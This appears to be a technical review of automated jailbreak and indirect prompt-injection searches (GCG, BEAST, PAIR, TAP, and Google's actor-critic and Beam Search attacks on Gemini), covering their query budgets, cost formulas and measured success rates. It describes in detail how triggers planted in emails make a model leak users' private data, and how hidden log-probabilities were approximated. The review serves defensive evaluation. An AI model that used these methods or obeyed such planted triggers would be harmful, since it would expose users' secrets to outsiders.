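# Adaptive search attacks on language-model guardrails: Beam Search, Tree of Attacks with Pruning, actor-critic methods and what they cost

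## Guardrails, adaptive attacks and how an attack's cost is counted

A large language model is a program that continues text, and developers train it further to follow instructions. Because they don't want it to follow every instruction, they add guardrails, which are measures meant to stop the model from doing harm on request or through manipulation. Researchers test guardrails by attacking them, and much of this work is now automated. A program writes a text, tries it on the model, scores the result and writes a better one. The resources such a search needs matter as well as its success, because a guardrail that can be broken with a few cents of computing stops far fewer people than one that takes an expert a week to break.

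### Jailbreaks, injections and the guardrails against them

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. For example, a user asks a chatbot for a defamatory article about a public figure and, when it declines, rewords the request until it complies. In an indirect prompt injection, an outsider attacks the user through content that the model reads. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin et al., 2025) gives the example of a person who regularly asks Google's Gemini model to summarise unread emails. An outsider who knows this habit sends an email with an instruction buried in it. Gemini reads the email and, if the attack works, forwards the person's private mail to the outsider. The trigger is the text that the attacker optimises and then plants or sends.

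Injection works because current models do not reliably separate instructions, which they should trust, from data, which they should not. Training a model to avoid offensive or dangerous content does not fix this, because an injection can make the model misuse a legitimate action, for example by forwarding an email to the wrong person. Jailbreaks mostly concern content that endangers the public, as *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) points out, while injections hurt a particular user by leaking data, deleting files or sending messages in that user's name.

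The three kinds of guardrail are training, added instructions and filters. In training, developers collect attacks, pair each with the response they want, and train the model on the pairs. Added instructions change only what the model reads. For example, a developer can put markers around retrieved material and tell the model not to treat anything between them as an instruction, or repeat the user's request after the material so that the model still follows it. Filters are separate checks that block any input or output they classify as harmful. Some read the model's hidden reasoning or internal activations instead of the visible text. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) expect filters that read activations to be harder to bypass in many cases, because they work on the same computation that produces the answer.

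All of these guardrails can make a model less useful. A strict filter blocks harmless messages, and an instruction never to reveal private data hinders a user who wants to send a passport number to a travel agent. Commercial products usually combine several guardrails, so testing the model alone does not test the whole product.

### The search loop and its score

Nearly all automated attacks share one loop, which Nasr and colleagues break into four stages: propose, score, select and update. An attacker model or a random procedure proposes candidate texts. The attacker runs each candidate against the target model, and a judge scores the outcome. The judge may be another model or a simple check on whether the target made the forbidden function call. The attacker keeps the best candidates and uses them to shape the next proposals, for instance by showing the attacker model its earlier failures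 with comments. One pass through the loop is called an attack step.

Families of attack differ in how they carry out these four steps. Gradient methods use the model's weights to calculate which word changes should help. Reinforcement learning retrains the attacker model to improve its proposals. Search methods usually leave the attacker model unchanged and manage a pool of candidates. Human red-teamers, who attack a system to test it, go through the same steps by trial and error.

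Much depends on the score. Suppose the attacker learns only whether a candidate succeeded. Early in the search almost every candidate fails, all of them score zero, and the selection step has nothing to choose between. Nasr and colleagues observe that a yes-or-no score essentially turns the search into random guessing. Shi and colleagues write this kind of score as a loss, a number the attacker tries to make small, over N practice conversations:

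loss = (1/N) × (number of conversations in which the attack fails)

With an averaged loss, an attacker can see that a trigger that succeeds ten times in fifty is better than one that succeeds five times. But until a trigger succeeds at least once, the loss stays at 1 whatever the attacker changes.

An attacker who can see probabilities has a better option, which is to average the negative logarithm of p, the probability that the model assigns to the harmful function call:

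loss = −(1/N) × (sum of log p over the conversations)

If a change of wording raises p from one in a million to one in ten thousand, a yes-or-no test of each version would almost certainly record two failures. But the log-probability rises from −13.8 to −9.2, so a search that uses it keeps the change.

Attackers who can't see the model's probabilities need another way to give attempts a graded score. In one attack, Shi and colleagues used edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn the model's output into the function call the attacker wants. A response that calls the right function but omits the private data therefore scores better than an unrelated reply. Nasr and colleagues had a critic model rate each attempt from 1 to 10 and also gave the attacker model the target's responses. They did not find log-probability useful in their search, so a finer score does not always work better.

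A graded score is also only a proxy for success, and a search can raise the score without making the attack more successful. Against one defence, the attacker model that Nasr and colleagues trained raised its score by repeating a string many times, since language models tend to echo repeated text. The researchers learned nothing about the defence from this increase.

### What the attacker can see

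The scores an attacker can use depend on their access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show what small changes would move the output in a given direction. With grey-box access, the attacker sees outputs and their probabilities, and with black-box access, only the outputs. These terms vary, and Nasr and colleagues classify grey-box access as black-box access "with logits", which are the raw numbers behind the probabilities.

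Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access to it. Shi and colleagues treat grey-box access to closed models as realistic even when the provider does not publish probabilities, because attackers can often approximate them indirectly.

An attacker may also have different access while preparing an attack than while delivering it. For example, they may optimise a text on an open model and then send it to a closed one, hoping it transfers. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Risk Under Pressure*, using Qwen3-8B, an open model, as a stand-in for a closed target. Texts optimised on a different model succeeded on 15 percent of test requests. That rate is low, but the attack requires no access to the target's internals.

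### Why a test assumes an informed opponent

A static attack is a fixed text written without regard to the defence under test, while an adaptive attack is designed or optimised against that defence. Security researchers insist on adaptive attacks because of Kerckhoffs' principle, the nineteenth-century cryptographic rule of assuming that the opponent knows how the system works. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) apply this rule to machine learning in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They still allow a defender to keep a secret, such as an encryption key, if the defender can replace it easily and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. A hidden instruction that users can coax out of a chatbot does not meet these conditions.

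The same paper shows why ordinary random testing cannot fill the gap. If a system fails once in a billion inputs, a million random trials have just under a 0.1 percent chance of exposing the failure, but an attacker does not choose inputs at random. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that an attacker needs only one way through, while a defender has to show that none exists.

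Static tests are still useful for the narrower purpose of setting a minimum standard. Timm and colleagues wanted such a standard, so they deliberately left out methods that query the target and adapt to its responses. A model's failure against recycled public techniques is much more informative than a pass, and they say that meeting their standard does not guarantee a secure model.

Researchers learned to distrust static tests through work on image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. An adversarial example is a picture altered so slightly that a person hardly notices, yet the classifier mislabels it. Many groups proposed defences, and most did well in their inventors' tests.

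In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner examined ten methods for detecting adversarial images. One method retrained a network to put adversarial images of handwritten digits in a separate class, and it caught 98.5 percent of attacks when the attacker didn't know about it. Carlini and Wagner then ran the same attack algorithm directly on the retrained network. The attack succeeded every time, and the images needed only about 10 percent more distortion than before. Tailored attacks also defeated the other nine methods.

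A year later, Athalye and colleagues studied nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on "obfuscated gradients". These defences disrupted the gradients that attacks follow but didn't remove the underlying weaknesses. Once the researchers recovered usable gradients, they broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. Similarly, a language-model guardrail that only distorts the score guiding an attacker's search will make the search fail without making the model safer.

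Inventors of defences responded by running adaptive tests of their own. The share of new defences with such a test rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, then picked thirteen recent defences and got around every one. In their own tests, the inventors had often reused an attack built for an earlier defence without adapting it. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and always need tuning to each defence.

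That conclusion is awkward for anyone who wants to test language models by automatic search. Nasr and colleagues offer a partial answer. They took general-purpose loops, chose a method and a score to suit each defence, and bypassed twelve published defences, most of them with success rates above 90 percent. This still required manual work, but in the set-up. They also concede that automated attacks on language models are slow and expensive by the standards of image research, and that skilled people routinely outdo them. Cost was rarely discussed for image defences because a simple, cheap algorithm could break them, but it is part of the result when the target is a language model.

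### What a success rate counts

Most studies report an attack success rate, or ASR. Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, define it for a list of m forbidden requests, with one run of the attack on each:

ASR = (number of requests on which the attack succeeds) / m

A success on the first query counts the same as a success on the last permitted query. Ehghaghi and colleagues give the example of two models that receive the request for a defamatory article. One complies on the first attempt and the other on the tenth, but both score 100 percent.

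Studies calculate attack success rates over different denominators. For a jailbreak, the denominator is usually a list of forbidden requests. For an injection, it may be a set of conversations that the attacker never saw, on which a single trigger has to work. In a human competition, it may be every submission, including those from beginners. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two success rates can be compared only if they estimate the same kind of quantity and each measures it validly. Their analogy is a drug trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one.

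Retries are the most common reason success rates are misread. If a request gets through 5 percent of the time on a single try, at least one of fifty independent tries will succeed about 92 percent of the time. Either figure could appear in a paper as the success rate of the same attack on the same model.

The judge is another source of error. Timm and colleagues' automatic judge missed 21 of the 61 responses on biological topics that human labelers counted as successful jailbreaks.

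### From attack steps to dollars and hours

An attack step is the least precise unit of cost because one step can contain any number of queries, or calls to the target model. Shi and colleagues tried each trigger on 25 to 50 conversations per step so that it would work on more than one, so 100 steps would take 2,500 to 5,000 queries. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a white-box attack that swaps pieces of a short suffix one at a time, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each by Nasr and colleagues' count, or 256,000 queries to optimise one suffix.

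Queries matter to a defender for a reason unrelated to money: each call to a live service is another chance to notice the attacker. Menon and Cheng therefore propose a discounted success rate. A failed attack still scores 0, and a successful one scores

1 − 0.2 × (K/N)²

where K is the number of extra calls and N the maximum allowed. They applied it to PAIR, an attack in which one model rewrites a prompt for another over twenty rounds. On three small open models PAIR's rate fell from 60 to 48 percent, from 31 to 24.8 and from 17 to 13.6. Every one of those is exactly four-fifths of the original, so each success carried the full penalty and the new figure holds no information that the old one lacked. The idea is sound, but it needs a record of when each attack first succeeded. It also fits only searches against a live service, because queries to an attacker's own copy of an open model alert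 nobody.

Queries differ in how much computation they take. Ehghaghi and colleagues count an attack's arithmetic operations, borrowing from classical security the idea of a work factor, which is the computation needed to break a system. One pass through a model takes roughly two operations per parameter per token (a word or piece of a word). They add up the passes through the target, the judge and any attacker model, plus the gradient work if the attack needs it. On one version of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, they measured the average computation per request by the time half the requests had succeeded. Ready-made templates took 41 trillion operations, PAIR 80 trillion and GCG 521 trillion. All three attacks were limited to ten steps.

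Tokens are the practical measure of an attack's cost when the models sit behind a paid service. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) adds up input and output tokens for the attacker, target and judge models. It also includes reasoning tokens that don't appear in the reply, taken from the provider's usage statistics. Counting only the visible text would understate the cost of attacking a reasoning model.

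Prices turn tokens into dollars, and people's time completes the sum:

**cost = target queries × price per query + attacker-model and judge-model calls + labour**

*The Trojan Example* (2025), a jailbreak paper, calculates the cost of a five-round attack on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each round costs $0.00358 for the target query and $0.00010 for the attacker model, and costs outside the rounds add $0.00014. The total is $0.0185 per attempt, nearly all of it for the target. The calculation includes no cost for a judge or for labour.

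Because some attempts fail, *TRACE* (2026) divides the average cost per attempt by the success rate to get the cost per success. At a success rate of 50 percent, $0.0185 per attempt becomes $0.037 per success. *TRACE* also divides the cost per success on a defended model by the cost per success on the same model without the defence. A ratio of 1 means that the defence has not made a successful attack more expensive.

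An attack costs less per use when the attacker can reuse the result. A universal jailbreak works across many forbidden requests, and a good injection trigger works on many users, so the attacker pays for the search only once. Shi and colleagues put the attacker's cost for a highly successful trigger against an undefended Gemini 2.0 at under $10, and the attacker could send that trigger to many people.

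Published estimates omit labour more often than any other cost. Timm and colleagues state that their dollar figures assume an attacker who already has their tools, so the figures are fair for ranking models but not as absolute prices. Labour can far exceed all the other costs. At an assumed wage of $100 an hour, seven hours of expert work costs $700, nearly 38,000 times the roughly two cents in the worked case.

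Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing at the UK AI Security Institute, reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. The testers still broke every system they tried, so the improvement was visible in the time required but not in the success rate.

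## The search attacks of 2023 and 2024 and how they spend queries

Until mid-2023, automated searches could not reliably find jailbreaks in text. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) tested two existing attacks on GPT-2, an older model with no safety training, and Vicuna, an open chat model with some. At best, the attacks made GPT-2 produce a chosen toxic phrase in 84 percent of trials and Vicuna in 8 percent. The attacks also failed on test cases where a brute-force search had already shown that a successful input existed, so the low success rate on Vicuna did not prove that its safety training worked.

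Text is hard to search because it is discrete. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter and follow the gradient, but can't change a word by a small amount. The methods that appeared over the next eight months handled this problem differently, so their query counts differ by a factor of thousands.

### Searching over tokens

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, July 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG adds a 20-token suffix to a forbidden request and repeatedly changes the suffix to reduce a loss, the negative log-probability of an affirmative opening to the reply. The loss covers only the opening because a harmful request has many possible answers, and a model that has started to comply usually carries on.

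Each step of GCG changes one token. With 20 positions and a vocabulary of at least 30,000 tokens, there are at least 600,000 possible swaps, too many to test. GCG uses the gradient to estimate which swaps would lower the loss and shortlists the 256 most promising at each position, or 5,120 in all. It then draws 512 of these at random, runs each through the model to measure the actual loss, and makes the best swap. The standard setting repeats this 500 times, which accounts for the 256,000 queries that later papers attribute to GCG. These queries all run on the attacker's own copy of a model, however, and each computes a probability without generating a full reply.

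The wide shortlist greatly raises the success rate. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, is nearly identical to GCG, but it picks one position in advance and considers swaps only there. With the same number of evaluations per step, AutoPrompt forced Vicuna to produce an exact harmful string in 25 percent of cases, compared with 88 percent for GCG. On Llama 2, an open model from Meta with more extensive safety training, the figures were 3 and 57 percent.

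The search is long, but an attacker can reuse the suffix it finds. One suffix optimised on 25 requests also worked on 98 of 100 new requests to Vicuna, and another worked on 84 of 100 to Llama 2. Suffixes optimised on open models also transferred to closed ones. When Zou and colleagues tried four such suffixes on each of 388 requests, at least one worked for 86.6 percent of the requests on GPT-3.5 and 46.9 percent on GPT-4, but only 2.1 percent on Claude 2. Success on closed models rose during the first half of a 500-step run and then began to fall, apparently because the suffix had overfitted to the open models.

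*Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* (Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues, 2024) introduced BEAST, an attack that needs no gradients. It uses beam search, a standard way of generating text that keeps several partial texts at once. BEAST writes its suffix from left to right. It keeps k partial suffixes and, for each, samples k possible next tokens from the target model's predictions. It scores all k × k extensions by how likely they make the target model to open its reply affirmatively, and keeps the best k. After 40 tokens, it returns the best suffix found.

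The attacker chooses k, which determines how many extensions BEAST scores. With k = 3, it scores 9 extensions for each of the 39 tokens after the first, or 351 in total. On a small Vicuna model, this took 10 seconds and succeeded on 66 percent of requests. With k = 15, it scores 225 extensions per token, or 8,775 in total, which is about a thirtieth of GCG's evaluations. This took 2.65 minutes and succeeded on 98 percent of requests.

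BEAST's automatic test was lenient, counting an attack as successful if just one of five replies contained no stock refusal phrase. Still, human raters who checked 50 of the k = 15 attacks put the success rate at 96 percent. Llama 2 was much more resistant, with a success rate of 12 percent after two minutes of search.

Token search has kept improving. According to *Claudini* (2026), there are more than 30 methods descended from GCG, and AI agents that started from them designed a new one that raised attack success against an open OpenAI safety filter from 48 to 80 percent.

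### Rewriting whole prompts

GCG and BEAST both need information from inside the target model. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attack called Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR) could work using only the target's replies.

The attacker model receives the forbidden goal and writes a prompt. The target answers without memory of earlier attempts, and a judge model labels the answer a success or a failure. After a failure, the prompt, answer and label go into the attacker model's conversation history. The attacker model then writes a short assessment of what to improve, followed by a new prompt.

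PAIR runs 30 of these conversations, or streams, in parallel and stops each after three rounds, so it uses at most 90 queries per request. It apparently gains more from starting new streams than from extending existing ones. The researchers found that most successes came on the first or second round, and that the attacker model got stuck in a loop in streams of more than 50 rounds.

On a list of 100 requests, PAIR succeeded on 88 percent with Vicuna, 73 percent with Gemini Pro, 48 percent with GPT-4, 4 percent with Llama 2 and none with Claude 2. Successful attacks on Vicuna took ten queries on average, and the average run against it lasted 34 seconds and cost $0.026. GCG needed 1.8 hours on a data-centre graphics processor and succeeded on 56 percent of the same requests. Zou and colleagues had measured 99 percent for GCG on a smaller Vicuna model, using other requests and a different standard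 of success, so GCG's success rate depends on how it is tested.

The judge affects the query count as well as the success rate. Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard as the judge because it raised few false alarms. On 100 examples with human labels, it wrongly flagged 7 percent of the failed attacks as jailbreaks but missed 47 percent of the real ones. Each missed jailbreak wastes queries because the search continues after it has succeeded.

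### Tree of Attacks with Pruning

Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, found that PAIR wasted many of its queries. Its streams all start from the same conversation history, so many of the first prompts used nearly identical strategies. The attacker model also tended to drift away from the forbidden request and ask for something else. Their method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), keeps the rewriting loop but lets each prompt branch into several versions and discards the weak ones. Its settings are the branching factor b, the width w and the depth D. Each round works as follows:

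1. The attacker model writes b new versions from every prompt in the current set. It can see the history of that branch, including the target's replies and their scores.
2. An evaluator model checks whether each version still asks for the forbidden information, and TAP deletes those that do not. If the request is about cutting down a stop sign, for example, TAP deletes a version about repairing one. This check comes before any contact with the target, so a deleted version costs no target query.
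3. TAP sends the remaining versions to the target. The evaluator model, now acting as the judge, scores each reply from 1 to 10.
4. If a reply scores 10, the search stops and returns the prompt that produced it.
5. Otherwise, TAP keeps the w prompts with the highest scores and begins the next round from them. After D rounds without a 10, the search ends in failure.

*Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (Morasso, Hameed and colleagues, 2026) describes TAP as beam search over prompts. TAP's structure resembles BEAST's, but its beam holds whole prompts instead of partial suffixes. A single PAIR stream is equivalent to TAP with branching factor b = 1 and no pruning.

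The maximum number of target queries follows from these steps. The search starts from one prompt, the original request. If n prompts enter a round, the attacker model writes b × n versions. In the worst case all of them stay on topic, so TAP sends them all, and at most w survive to the next round. The number of prompts entering round t is therefore b^(t−1) or w, whichever is smaller:

**maximum queries = sum, for t = 1 to D, of b × min(w, b^(t−1))**

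With b = 3, w = 4 and D = 3, round 1 uses 3 queries, and all 3 prompts survive because there is room for 4. Round 2 uses 3 × 3 = 9 queries, after which TAP cuts the 9 prompts to 4. Round 3 uses 3 × 4 = 12 queries, for a total of 3 + 9 + 12 = 24. Multiplying b × w × D gives a simpler but looser limit of 36, which would be the total if every round started with 4 prompts.

Mehrotra and colleagues used b = 4, w = 10 and D = 10, which allows at most 4 + 16 + (8 × 40) = 340 queries, although they quote the looser limit of 400. Actual searches used far fewer because they stopped at the first success and deleted off-topic versions.

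The researchers tested TAP and PAIR on 50 forbidden requests, with a Vicuna model as the attacker and GPT-4 as the evaluator. A 2024 revision of the paper added GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus as targets. Their mean query counts include failed searches, whereas Chao and colleagues averaged only over successful ones.

| Target | TAP success | TAP mean queries | PAIR success | PAIR mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
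| Vicuna-13B | 98% | 11.8 | 94% | 14.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4% | 66.4 | 0% | 60.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76% | 23.1 | 56% | 37.7 |
| GPT-4 | 90% | 28.8 | 60% | 39.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84% | 22.5 | 44% | 47.1 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 16.2 | 78% | 40.3 |
| PaLM 2 | 98% | 16.2 | 86% | 27.6 |
| Gemini Pro | 96% | 12.4 | 81% | 11.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 116.2 | 24% | 55.0 |

Newer models have long since replaced all of these, so the table is useful for comparing the two searches but not for judging current products. TAP succeeded more often on every target and usually needed fewer queries. The main exception was Claude 3 Opus, where TAP needed twice as many.

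TAP's lead over PAIR shrinks when humans judge the results. On GPT-4, TAP's success rate was 74 percent by human labels instead of 90, while PAIR's stayed at 60, so the gap fell from 30 points to 14. GPT-4 both evaluated responses during the search and judged the final results. Its false-positive rate was 13 percent, and each false positive could end a search early and then be counted as a success.

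The researchers tested which parts of TAP mattered by removing them one at a time and attacking GPT-4 Turbo. Without the off-topic check, success fell from 84 to 72 percent and the mean number of queries rose from 22.5 to 55.4. Success can fall because off-topic prompts take places among the w survivors that useful prompts could have filled. Without branching, success fell to 48 percent, even though the researchers allowed 40 repeats per request, which brought the mean to 33.1 queries. With only 50 requests, the drop from 84 to 72 percent amounts to six requests and could be chance. Branching's effect on success and the off-topic check's effect on queries are both much larger.

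The choice of evaluator mattered even more. With GPT-3.5 as the evaluator, TAP's success rate on GPT-4 Turbo fell to 4 percent, with an average of 4.4 queries, because the weaker model kept marking attempts as successful too early. Finer scores made no difference. When GPT-4 gave yes-or-no scores instead of scores from 1 to 10, TAP succeeded on 86 percent of requests with an average of 23.4 queries.

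This result may still be compatible with the view of Nasr and colleagues that a yes-or-no score turns a search into guessing, because TAP's attacker model also reads the target's replies, which contain more information than the score. In addition, TAP uses the scores to choose which prompts to keep only when more than ten remain at the end of a round. At these settings that usually takes about 20 queries, and many of the searches had probably ended by then.

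TAP saves target queries partly by making more calls to other models. Each new version requires one call to the attacker model and another for the off-topic check, and each version that reaches the target requires a third for the judge. With GPT-4 as the evaluator, attacks on the commercial models cost less than $3 per request. PAIR's figure of $0.026, which could be a hundred times lower, comes from a test with open models in every role, so model prices probably explain much of the difference.

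The attacker model can change the result as much as the search method does. Morasso and colleagues ran TAP with b = 3 against GPT-OSS 120B, a newer open model from OpenAI, using five attacker models. Success ranged from 41 to 94 percent, and mean queries from 69 down to 30. The attacker's size did not reliably predict success, as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters succeeded on 58 percent of requests and a Granite model with 8 billion on 89 percent. Google also adapted TAP and a beam search for injection attacks on Gemini, and researchers ran TAP against Claude models in 2026.

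### Access, computation and ease of filtering

Searching over tokens requires more access than searching over sentences. GCG needs the target's weights and BEAST needs its token probabilities, while PAIR and TAP need only its replies. Against a fully closed model, a token attacker must develop prompts on another model and rely on them transferring, which soon became less dependable. Mehrotra and colleagues found that none of 50 GCG suffixes optimized on Vicuna worked on GPT-4, and they suspected OpenAI's updates were responsible. Of 42 TAP prompts that worked on GPT-4 Turbo, 24 also worked on GPT-4 and 34 on GPT-4o, but only 6 worked on Claude 3 Opus. Chao and colleagues suggest that meaningful prompts transfer better because they target weaknesses that models share through similar training data.

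Query counts overstate the difference in computation between GCG and PAIR. On Tulu 3, Ehghaghi and colleagues found that GCG used only about 6.5 times as much computation as PAIR, a far smaller gap than GCG's 256,000 queries to PAIR's 90 would suggest. However, they limited GCG to ten steps of 128 candidates each, 1/200 of its standard budget, so their measurements don't show what a full GCG run can achieve.

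They also found that the computation GCG needs grows faster than PAIR's as the target model gets larger. When the target went from the Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to the one with 7 billion, the computation needed to succeed on half the requests rose 20-fold for GCG but only 2.5-fold for PAIR. Most of GCG's increase comes from the size of the target, because nearly all its computation goes into running that model and the larger one has 14 times as many parameters. PAIR uses part of its computation to run an attacker model whose size does not change.

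Sentence attacks are also harder to filter. GCG's suffixes look like gibberish, whereas PAIR and TAP produce readable prompts. BEAST falls in between because it samples tokens that are plausible under the model, but its text becomes less readable as k increases. Readability matters against a perplexity filter, which blocks text that is too improbable under a language model. In Chao and colleagues' test on Vicuna, such a filter cut GCG's success rate from 56 to 3 percent but PAIR's only from 88 to 81 percent. On GPT-3.5, however, the filter cut PAIR's success rate from 51 to 17 percent.

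Sadasivan and colleagues ran a similar test on BEAST. With one minute of search, the filter reduced BEAST's success rate from 89 to 70 percent. A second minute raised the rate to 96 percent on the undefended model, but the rate with the filter stayed at 70 percent.

The perplexity results for GCG and PAIR come from static tests, in which Chao and colleagues generated prompts against an undefended model and then passed them to the defended one. An attacker who knows about the filter can include readability in the score, as some later gradient attacks do, so the 3 percent for GCG is not a reliable estimate of how well the filter would work against such an attacker.

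Blocking readable attacks requires a filter that classifies text by its meaning. Mehrotra and colleagues used Llama Guard to replace their target models' unsafe replies with refusals, then ran TAP against the filtered models. On GPT-4o, the success rate was 96 percent with the filter and 94 percent without it, but the mean number of queries rose from 16.2 to 50.0 when the filter was added.

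## Google's three attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.0

A jailbreak search such as the original TAP succeeds when the target gives any one of many harmful answers. An indirect prompt injection has fewer ways to succeed, because the model must take a specific action with a specific user's data. In May 2025, Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind published tests of three automated searches for such injections. They first attacked a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash with no defence against injection.

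Google DeepMind concedes in *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025), its announcement of this work, that no model is completely immune. Its stated goal is to make attacks "much harder, costlier, and more complex". To tell whether a defence makes attacks costlier, Google first had to know what they cost against an undefended model.

### The attacker's goal

In every test, the user has already told Gemini a secret: a passport number, a US social security number or a password reset token. The user then asks for a summary of their latest email or of a meeting in their calendar. Gemini calls a function to fetch it, and the fetched text contains the attacker's trigger. The attack succeeds if Gemini then calls a second function that reveals the secret to the attacker, for example by emailing it to an address the attacker controls or writing it into the description of a calendar event that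 the attacker shares with the user. If Gemini only prints the text of the function call in its reply, no data leaves the account and the attack fails.

The attacker writes the trigger without knowing the secret or the earlier conversation, so one text has to work on many people. Shi and colleagues express this goal as an expectation:

**best trigger = the x that maximises E[ A( M(u, d, x), d ) ]**

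Here u is the user's request, d is the private data and x is the trigger. M(u, d, x) is the model's output given all three. A is 1 if that output contains the attacker's function call with d in the right format, and 0 otherwise. E is the average over all the requests and private data the trigger might be used on. Because A is either 0 or 1, this average is the chance that the trigger works on a randomly chosen request and private data.

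An attacker can't calculate this average because they don't know what real users ask or which secrets those users have mentioned, so they can only practise on synthetic conversations. Shi and colleagues constructed 2,000 of these for each setting, some of them ten turns long and each with its own history and secret, and divided them into training, validation and test sets. The searches optimised triggers on random batches from the training set, and the success rates come from 500 test conversations.

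The twelve settings covered every combination of three kinds of secret, two functions (email and calendar) and two trigger formats (plain text and JSON). JSON, a structured format in which programs exchange data, can make the attack harder because it restricts how the attacker lays out the trigger.

The expectation in the goal covers different user requests, but within a setting, all the synthetic conversations used for practice end with the same request. A high success rate therefore shows that a trigger works across histories and secrets, but not whether it would work if the user asked for something else.

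Later work suggests that how well a trigger carries over to unfamiliar tasks can depend on the model attacked. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) adapted TAP to attack assistants that work with office tools, banking, travel booking or the messaging service Slack. They optimised reusable triggers on 18 combinations of user task and attacker goal, none from travel. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the triggers worked almost as well on travel tasks as on familiar ones. On OpenAI's GPT-5, they worked in 4.7 percent of attempts overall and on none of the travel tasks.

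### How each search revises a trigger

In Google's **actor-critic** attack, one language model, the actor, writes a trigger. The target model returns the log-probability of the function call that the attacker wants. Another model, the critic, uses this score to write feedback for the actor, for example that the last attempt was too direct. The actor then writes a new trigger, and the loop repeats until one succeeds.

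The name "actor-critic" comes from reinforcement learning, where the actor is a program whose parameters change in response to rewards, and the critic is a learned estimate of how much reward to expect. In Google's attack, the name instead refers to two models that exchange text to improve the trigger.

For contrast, *Learning to Inject* (2026) describes an attack that does use reinforcement learning. The attacker model writes a group of triggers for the same goal, and each receives a reward R. The training method then compares each trigger with its group:

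advantage = (R − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes the attacker model more likely to write triggers like those with a positive advantage. If three triggers get rewards of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, their advantages are about −1.2, 0 and +1.2, so the model gets a clear signal even though all three rewards are low. If all three get the same reward, the model learns nothing from them. The reward also compares each trigger with the best one found so far, which can help separate triggers that all fail. This training method has no critic in the reinforcement-learning sense.

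Google's **Beam Search** starts with a plain request to send the private data to the attacker. It adds random tokens to the end and measures the log-probability of the function call again. It keeps the tokens if the probability has risen and removes them otherwise. The search maintains a beam of the best candidates and drops those with low scores. Its triggers end in gibberish because the added tokens are random, whereas BEAST draws its tokens from the target's own predictions.

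Shi and colleagues also considered GCG but dropped it because, in preliminary tests, Beam Search was more efficient at finding triggers that worked across prompts. Hofer and colleagues later found a possible reason. When they replaced GCG's gradient with random proposals on Qwen3-4B and kept everything else the same, about 33 percent of attempts succeeded, compared with about 25 percent with the gradient. If gradients contribute this little to injection attacks, an attacker loses little by working without them.

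Like the original, Google's version of **TAP** uses only the target's text, but it scores attempts by edit distance instead of a judge's rating. Shi and colleagues also built a fourth method, Linear Generation, which rewrites successful triggers to fit new scenarios. It can produce thousands of triggers in the time the other attacks take to find a handful, and Google used it mainly to create training data.

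The actor-critic attack and Beam Search both need probabilities, which many providers hide or only partly reveal. Shi and colleagues cite *Fun-tuning* (2025), by Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, as evidence that attackers can approximate them. *Fun-tuning* used Google's fine-tuning service, which lets customers train their own version of Gemini. The service reported a training loss, which measures how far the model's output is from the output the customer wanted. When the training steps were too small to change the model, this loss approximated the hidden log-probability. Labunets and colleagues reported this to Google in November 2024, and Google blocked this route by restricting the relevant settings in early April 2025, some weeks before Shi and colleagues cited the paper.

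An attacker may not need log-probabilities. *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (2025) describes an injection search that has the target model compare two candidates and uses its text replies to guide the search. On GPT-4o, this raised the success rate from 23.2 to 75.0 percent, compared with 76.8 percent for a search that used log-probabilities. On Claude Sonnet 3.7, which does not provide log-probabilities, the rate rose from 26.8 to 62.5 percent.

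### Why the scores were poor guides

Shi and colleagues found that the original TAP's judge ratings were useless for injections, because Gemini either called the function with the private data or did not. When an attack aims for an offensive paragraph, which can be written in many ways, a judge can tell whether a reply is getting closer. An injection might succeed only if Gemini calls a particular function with a particular passport number, so a failed attempt gives the judge much less to grade.

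Hofer and colleagues kept the judge and measured its errors. Their judge, GPT-5-mini, never missed a successful attack on Qwen3-4B, but only 52.3 percent of the attacks it marked as successful had succeeded. Its overall accuracy was 53.1 percent. These figures imply that it marked about 98 percent of all attempts as successful, so the search could hardly use its verdicts to choose between them. On GPT-5 it marked about a fifth of attempts as successful, and seven in ten of those had failed. Their version of TAP still had a success rate of 45.2 percent on Qwen3-4B, perhaps because the attacker model also saw the target's replies, as in the original TAP.

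Edit distance gives partial credit without a judge, but it measures only how closely the text matches the target call. A call with one wrong digit is one edit away but fails completely, and a reply that quotes the call to warn the user about it could score well.

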